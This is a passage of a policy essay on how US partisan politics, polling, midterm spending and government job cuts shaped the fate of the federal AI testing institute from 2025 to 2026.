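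The Texas Tribune named four Republican senators among the most ardent opponents of the moratorium on state AI regulation: Josh Hawley of Missouri, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Seventeen Republican governors also objected, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*, and the conservative Heritage Foundation called the plan a "federal AI power grab". Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia threatened to vote against the budget bill unless the Senate removed the moratorium, CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025) reports. Two of Trump's advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported it, as did companies such as Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

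Blackburn at first agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws. After the deal collapsed during a night of voting, she joined Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who had sponsored the 2024 bill on the institute, in an amendment to remove the ban entirely. The Senate passed it 99–1 on 1 July (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*).

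That count exaggerates how many Republicans opposed the ban. Cantwell needed only a handful of them, and many of the others probably voted with her once it was clear the ban would lose. Voting to keep state laws also didn't mean supporting the institute, since a senator such as Paul could object to Washington overruling the states and have no interest in testing AI models. Still, the vote shows that Republicans could oppose the White House's AI advisers in large numbers without treating it as disloyalty to the party.

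After the vote, Republican leaders tried again to override state laws and failed. Trump then ordered his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national policy. According to Politico's *Poll* (2026), Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed Trump's efforts and promoted an AI "bill of rights" that failed. In Utah, the administration told Republican legislators that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

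### Security, children and jobs

Most of the national Republicans in these disputes talked about protecting particular people, or about the threat from China, rather than asking for "AI safety". Moolenaar wrote about security and China. Blackburn argued that the ban would weaken state laws protecting children online. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said the ban would stop her state from acting against "deepfake AI child pornography".

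Hawley focuses on workers, and has said that AI is working "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and helping to install a rich elite. He and Cruz both distrust the large AI companies but disagree about regulating them. Cruz thinks the companies want safety rules to keep out smaller rivals, whereas Hawley thinks they will take too much power if states can't restrain them.

Some religious conservatives share Hawley's suspicion. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that campaigned against the ban on state laws, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), published in January 2026. Voters saw statements about AI without the speakers' names. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Hawley's statement about workers.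 Only 32% agreed with Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. The statements were about different things, so the figures measure how much people liked each message rather than how much they trusted its speaker.

The AI institute works on some of these Republican concerns more than others. Its daily security work includes testing Chinese models and looking for dangerous abilities. Its draft guidance on misuse covered AI-generated images of child abuse, but it has never had a role in chatbots marketed as children's friends, which 63% of the voters in the family institute's survey opposed. It does nothing about lost jobs. A Republican who fears AI companies might therefore support the institute, but won't necessarily do so.

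A few Republicans had wanted the government to have stronger powers over AI than the institute ever had. In 2024 the Senate considered a bill by John Thune, now its Republican majority leader, according to Government Technology's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*. The bill would have required NIST to monitor dangerous AI activity and let the Commerce Department enforce the rules. The article also describes a podcast in which Elon Musk told Cruz there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of machines taking over within ten years. Cruz did not dismiss the danger, but replied that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese".

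Research on state legislatures suggests why wording matters. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and followed AI bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. They found that legislators could often work across party lines because AI was new and not yet associated with either party. Sponsors could attach a bill to a less controversial subject and bring in experts both parties trusted. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to subjects the parties already disagreed on. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted took part, so the case studies are better evidence than the survey. Their account fits the institute's history, since Biden's order had grouped AI testing with equity in hiring and policing, and Moolenaar linked it to competition with China instead.

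### What voters think

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has some of the best figures by party. The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, recruits its panel by random sampling, whereas many pollsters use online volunteers. The centre asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI. In June and July 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans answered "too little", and only 9% of Republicans answered "too much".

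Other pollsters asked about particular policies. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 2,509 adults in February 2026 for *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters that June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, included a direct choice between "safety" and "innovation". *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes a 2025 poll in which majorities of both parties favoured strict regulation.

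| View | Survey | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI strictly | Eichen and colleagues, 2025 | 66% | 54% |
| Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% |
| A new federal agency should monitor AI and enforce rules | Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | 85% | 79% |
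| AI that makes critical decisions should first pass a government test | Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | 82% | 78% |
| Companies should have to test models before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 72% | 72% |
| Congress should authorise the federal AI testing office | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 67% | 66% |
| Government should test the most capable models for national security | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 56% | 65% |

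The parties are furthest apart on regulation in general and closest on testing, and Republicans support national security tests more than Democrats do. Differences between pollsters may explain some of this pattern, but it also appears within the AI Policy Institute's survey. In that survey, Democrats were six points more favourable than Republicans to government-led standards and nine points less favourable to national security tests.

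Some of the surveys were likely to find agreement between the parties. The AI Policy Institute wants more regulation, and its questions described the rules in appealing terms such as "guardrails". The Maryland researchers chose their questions because earlier surveys had shown support in both parties. The surveys are therefore a poor guide to how much Americans agree about AI overall, but they still show high Republican support for the policies they asked about.

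Two of the Maryland results are hard to reconcile with the charge of "woke AI". First, 78% of Republicans supported the proposed test for AI used in hiring, lending and insurance, which was meant partly to make sure that programs "do not have unintended biases". Cruz's 2024 amendment would have stopped agencies from even recommending many such checks. The respondents may have taken "biases" to cover more than race and sex, but the idea of testing for bias did not put most of them off. Second, 81% of Republicans in the same survey favoured a treaty against weapons that fire without a direct human command. Trump had called Anthropic "woke" that month in a dispute partly about autonomous weapons.

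Republican voters also worry about AI's dangers. In the Massachusetts poll, 53% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats thought that AI threatened humanity's future. When Annenberg asked in 2026 about AI's effects over the next ten years, 57% of Republicans expected it to harm children's safety online and 50% expected it to harm jobs, compared with 66% of Democrats in both cases. Blackburn, Paxton and Hawley had also chosen children's safety and jobs as their subjects.

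Voters want the government involved, but they don't trust it completely. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 62% preferred government-led standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Navigator Research published in October, found that people given a wider choice most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarises a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month, in which most voters thought that Trump's administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

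An office of government scientists that looked independent of politics might satisfy many of these people. But the institute's staff reportedly answer informally to the White House, which makes it harder for the institute to look independent.

### Experiments on parties and messages

Polls like these cannot show how much the partisan label matters, because they usually describe a policy without saying who proposed it. To find out, researchers could describe the same office to all respondents, tell half that Biden created it and half that Trump did, and vary its name between "AI Safety Institute" and "Center for AI Standards and Innovation". Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

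In the family institute's survey, Toscano and Stone told each person about a hypothetical candidate for Congress, with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, and asked whether this made the person more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. In the 17 states where Trump did best, his supporters were less likely to vote for Republican candidates who wanted to override state AI laws, but in Democratic states his supporters were more likely to vote for them.

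The result suggests that a Republican politician can support some AI rules without losing Republican voters. But the researchers tested only how a position affects support for a candidate, not whether a party's name changes support for the position. They also urged caution about what people say about changing their votes.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2024 experiment that varied the message instead. Some of its 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy saw invented political statements about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement, which predicted lost jobs and promised to protect workers, increased the share who wanted action from politicians by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. People who initially viewed the technology favourably responded more to the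 pessimistic statement, and those who viewed it unfavourably responded more to the optimistic one, so the messages brought the two groups closer together.

That is what one would expect if many people had not yet made up their minds. It might not hold for statements from real politicians, however, because the researchers deliberately left out names and parties. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between packages of AI rules. People strongly preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and they preferred government authority to private authority. This study has the same limit, because the packages did not come with a party's name.

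### Were the parties separating by late 2026?

Republican local officials were less supportive of AI regulation than Democratic ones before the institute existed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports this gap in surveys from both 2022 and 2023, though by 2023 most Republican officials favoured regulation and the gap seemed to be shrinking.

Annenberg's two surveys in 2026 show no sign that the gap between Democratic and Republican voters was growing. Between the spring and the summer, the share answering "too little" rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Changes this small could be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres, the large computing sites that AI requires, rose much more, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

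Opinions of Trump's record were far more partisan. In *Trump and AI*, 40% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% of Republicans were unsure. Naming him in a question about testing could well divide the two parties' voters, even though they gave similar answers about safety.

Competition with China also divides voters. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split over whether to slow AI development if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead. Voters with that priority could still support the institute, because its tests do not require anyone to slow down.

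### Money in the midterms

AI companies and their critics both spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

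The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor. Leading the Future's rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the nonprofit did not spend the money on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

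Each network had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, so the donors thought both parties were worth trying to influence. Their most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, where they spent more than $21 million for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

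After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The biggest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help the Republican, Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

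Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. This is weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because Democrats did well across the country and Republicans on both sides of the AI dispute lost. Voters were clearer about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on the same day. But data centres affect a town's land and electricity bills, so a voter can oppose one without having an opinion on AI risks such as chatbots helping someone make a weapon.

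Pollsters disagreed about which party benefited from the issue. A New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small advantage on handling AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

The clearest sign of separation among politicians came from the left in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI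 that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress.

The institute tests models that developers volunteer, while Sanders and Casar's bill would make some models illegal. But both the institute's work and the bill come from people who worry about catastrophe, and a Republican who hears "AI safety" mainly from Sanders may come to associate it with a ban. Trump sharpened the contrast with Sanders the same month by ordering the government to adopt "super intelligence" as its term for AI.

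Voters' support for a ban depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 66% preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems, while 21% preferred the ban. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. More than 80% of both Democrats and Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. A politician in either party could support that condition without supporting Sanders's bill, but someone would have to determine whether a company had met it.

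## Other explanations for the institute's treatment

Republicans were attacking "AI safety" while Trump's officials reshaped the institute, but the attacks did not necessarily cause the changes. Trump wanted to undo what Biden had done, his advisers wanted less regulation, the whole government was reducing its staff, and any small office not established by statute is easy for an administration to change. These explanations differ in what they predict the institute would lose, and when.

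| Explanation | Timing | What officials cut | Who leaves | What they spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing Biden's acts | First weeks of the new term | Anything he signed or named | His appointees | Work that Congress or Trump's first administration began |
| Deregulation | When companies complain | Requirements, and advice that could become one | Nobody in particular | Voluntary services that companies value |
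| General job cuts | Government-wide deadlines | Whatever loses its staff | New employees and people ready to go | Nothing because of its subject |
| Small office, no statute | When a stronger official takes an interest | Independence and lead roles | Directors | Cheap work that nobody else wants |
| Partisan label | After public attacks | Work on fairness and speech | People with ties to effective altruism or Biden | Work that Republicans call security |

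### Undoing Biden's acts

The administration may have targeted the institute because it was Biden's creation. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left about two weeks later. Both events are consistent with this explanation. But the institute kept its Biden-era name until June 2025, and officials nearly kept the word "safety" even then. They also kept the testing agreements the institute had signed under Kelly.

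Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, described a similar case in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. The administration rescinded a long Biden order on using federal land for data centres, but it left agencies free to use such land and stayed enthusiastic about geothermal power, which the old order had encouraged. In June 2025 FedScoop listed several Biden policies that had carried over, including the use of federal land, the government's approach to managing its own AI, and the institute's core duties. Evidently, Trump's officials could cancel a Biden document and still keep much of what was in it.

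Hostility to Biden's programmes better explains what happened elsewhere in NIST. The CHIPS offices managed $39 billion in manufacturing incentives and $11 billion in research programmes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips*. Like the institute, they were new and had many employees on probation. More than half of the people NIST dismissed on 3 March 2025 worked in these offices. One dismissed employee said the offices had lost two-thirds of their staff, according to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) reported that Trump vowed that week to dismantle the 2022 law behind the subsidies.

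The CHIPS offices were not involved in the dispute over AI safety, yet they fared much worse than the institute. The comparison is imperfect, because NIST spared technical staff and many CHIPS employees probably managed subsidies, which left them more exposed to the cuts.

### Deregulation

People can want fewer rules for AI companies without objecting to "woke" chatbots. Tech Policy Press interpreted the 2025 renaming as a move towards "accelerationism", the view that AI should develop as fast as possible. In its view, the renamed office was aligning itself with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, which saw excessive regulation as a threat to American competitiveness.

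An administration that wanted to deregulate would remove obligations on companies and keep the services they like. The administration did both in 2025, when it ended the reporting requirement for the largest models and continued the voluntary tests. OpenAI had endorsed a statute for the institute in 2024, and by the summer of 2026 it was asking policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. An administration that took OpenAI's advice would have had good reason to keep the institute.

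But deregulation doesn't explain the rewritten agreement with research partners. Removing "AI fairness" from a list of skills did not free any company from a duty, and the new instruction to reduce "ideological bias" added to researchers' work.

A dislike of rules also explains the events of 2026 poorly. In May, a month after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said future models should come out "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, calling the change "a 180". Trump's order of 2 June ruled out compulsory licences, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the restrictions that led Anthropic to take its best models offline. Fear of cyberattacks explains those restrictions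 much better than a dislike of rules does, and it gave officials a new reason to want models tested.

### Job cuts across the government

The institute came closest to disappearing because of the government's rules on probationary employees, which had nothing to do with AI. When news of the planned dismissals broke in February 2025, Fortune (2025) wrote that the institute was "effectively done for". Bloomberg Government said more cautiously that its staff "could also face cuts".

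NIST dismissed far fewer people than it had planned, but it kept shrinking. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) reports that more than 700 people left the agency in 2025. The people dismissed in March and the roughly 80 who accepted a government offer of several months' pay to resign made up only about a fifth of that total. NIST completed no formal layoffs, so most of the others presumably resigned, retired or reached the end of their appointments. A hiring freeze made it hard to replace the people who left.

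The figures below are for 2025. The figure for NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which develops and tests computing standards, comes from CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026).

| Body | Share of staff lost |
|---|---|
| Federal civilian workforce | About 10% |
| Department of Energy | 15% |
| NIST | 17% |
| NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Nearly a quarter (about 89 people, leaving 289) |
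| CISA | More than a quarter |
| National Science Foundation | Over 30% |
| The institute | No public figure |

One of the laboratory's programmes checks the encryption in products that the government buys. Its last 30 checks took an average of 348 days. Its manager, David Hawes, told an advisory board that the programme had reduced its backlog "in spite of the loss" of staff. NIST's computer security division also lost a group leader and roughly ten other people in a single round of departures, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Neither party had made an issue of this work. Departures from the institute are therefore poor evidence of political hostility unless it lost a larger share of its staff than other parts of NIST did, and the figures to check this are not public.

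Congress's spending package for 2026 cut $13 million from NIST's laboratory programmes but provided $55 million for the agency's AI research and measurement and up to $10 million for the institute. Kevin Stine, the Information Technology Laboratory's director, said that emerging technologies and the administration's priorities would be at the "top of the list" for the remaining money. AI was one of the safer subjects to work on at NIST that year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republicans wanted to deprive the institute of money because of its label.

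### A small office without a statute

In July 2026 the AI policy newsletter Transformer wrote that the institute "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined". According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the institute's staff seem to have tested Anthropic's new models days before the company took them offline, but the results had little influence on the government's decision, which cabinet secretaries, White House staff and business leaders fought over among themselves. In May the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website about the institute's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without saying why.

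Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so it is not neutral on AI safety. But its account fits the rest of that year, when Trump gave the lead on cyber tests to larger agencies and officials paused the institute's public reports. The institute could run its own programme while few people in the White House cared about testing models, but no law reserved the work for it once they became interested.

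Britain's institute also lacks regulatory powers and has done better. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times the American institute's, even after counting the latter's extra money from a federal technology fund, and says it has more than three times the staff. The British institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by the Americans. Money and access to the head of government can apparently make up for much of the missing legal authority. Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the American institute to a stronger department, such as Energy.

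A statute might have protected the institute less than its supporters hoped. The CHIPS programme and CISA both had one and still suffered heavy losses. The lack of a statute also can't explain the direction of the changes. It allowed Howard Lutnick to rewrite the institute's mission in a press release, but another commerce secretary could have used the same freedom to order more work on fairness.

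### What only the partisan label explains

The new wording of the partner agreement is the best evidence that the label mattered. A wish to undo Biden's work might explain dropping "responsible AI", a phrase his officials liked, but not adding "ideological bias". Lutnick's complaint about censorship also came from the partisan argument, since he could have argued for lighter regulation without mentioning censorship.

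The removal of "safety" from the institute's name is weaker evidence of partisanship, because Britain's Labour government, which doesn't depend on Republican voters, had already replaced the word with "security" in its own institute's name. Labour may have wanted to please Trump, in which case the partisan label in the US affected Britain too, but it may also have thought that "security" described the work better.

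The partisan label is least useful for predicting who left the institute. Paul Christiano was the critics' main target in 2024, but Transformer still listed him as the institute's head of AI safety in July 2026, a year and a half into Trump's term. Collin Burns, whom critics had hardly mentioned, was director for four days. If officials had been trying to remove effective altruists, Christiano would have been the obvious person to start with.

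The White House may have objected only to Burns's former employer, Anthropic, or cared more about the director than about the technical staff. Unnamed officials also told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment, according to Goldman. That could have annoyed them whatever his last job had been.

### Why the institute survived, according to participants

No one who decided to keep the institute is known to have publicly explained why. Ball comes closest, because he defended the institute before joining the White House, where he helped write its AI policy.

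In *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an early 2025 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball argued that critics had confused two groups of people. Most of the institute's staff worried about catastrophic risks, he wrote, and such people usually gave little priority to bias or misinformation. He knew of no document from the institute that he would call "woke", and thought the label fitted its parent, NIST, better. The government needed to know whether AI could help someone launch a cyberattack or a biological attack, he argued, and if it closed the institute it would have to build the same expertise elsewhere. He wanted the institute to get more money.

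Ball was critical of Biden's policy. In *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast recorded on his last day at the White House that August, he said his impression was that people worried about catastrophe had often been "useful idiots" for others who wanted to put a political agenda into AI systems. He described officials saying they were worried about biological weapons and also about a model misgendering someone. His view is close to the partisan charge, but it doesn't attribute the political agenda to the people who ran the tests. An official who shared it would probably drop fairness and keep the tests, as Trump's officials did.

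Ball's account is incomplete. He spent only four months in the White House, arriving after the March dismissals had spared NIST's technical staff, and he doesn't explain in either interview why the institute survived. But he told Statecraft that the Action Plan was about three-quarters complete by late April, so the White House may have been planning new work for the institute before Lutnick accused it of censorship in June. Ball also said on the podcast that agencies had reviewed their assignments in advance and that nobody named in the plan was surprised, so Commerce presumably agreed to the work the White House assigned the institute.

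Brad Carson, whose advocacy group ARI had campaigned for the institute, said its mission continued because of "bipartisan support from lawmakers, industry groups, and the public". Carson had an interest in crediting a coalition that he helped organise. But there was evidence for his claim, including the China committee's letter to Lutnick in May.

Rob Reich, who served on the institute's leadership team under Kelly, traced its origins in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* to 2023, when the White House negotiated with AI companies for voluntary access to unreleased models, chiefly to test them for national security risks. On that account, the companies had agreed to the tests before the institute existed and had little reason to want it closed when the president changed. Reich worked there full-time only from April 2024 to January 2025.

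Conservatives outside government were still making Ball's argument a year after the renaming. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, said that the office had the right focus and needed more capacity.

### Comparison with the DHS board and CISA

Republicans had accused two earlier bodies of policing speech, and the three cases ended differently.

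| Body | Work that critics attacked | Other work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation Governance Board | Coordinating policy on false information | None | Abolished in 2022 |
| CISA | Election rumours and disinformation | Defending networks and infrastructure | Lost the disinformation work and many staff, kept cyber defence |
| The institute | Fairness, synthetic content and alleged censorship | Testing models for dangerous abilities | Lost its name and the work on fairness and synthetic content, kept testing |

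The pattern suggests that an attack on a body's politics does the most damage when the body does no other work that officials value. The board did no such work, so DHS lost very little by closing it. CISA and the institute both had technical staff who dealt with hacking, and officials in both parties wanted that work done.

Three cases can't prove this. All of them are well known because critics attacked them, so they don't show how similar offices fared when nobody attacked them. Different people also made the decisions. Biden's own homeland security secretary abolished the board, and CISA had stopped forwarding posts before Trump returned. The board was three weeks old when DHS paused it, while CISA was more than six years old and had a statute and thousands of employees when Trump began cutting it. Any of those differences might explain why the board was abolished and CISA was not.

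Hindsight can also make whatever survived look like the valuable part. The State Department's Global Engagement Center countered foreign propaganda, which its defenders could also call national security work, but it closed anyway. For a better test, researchers could list every office that Biden's administration created without a statute and compare the survival rates of those that Republicans had attacked before the 2024 election and those they had not.
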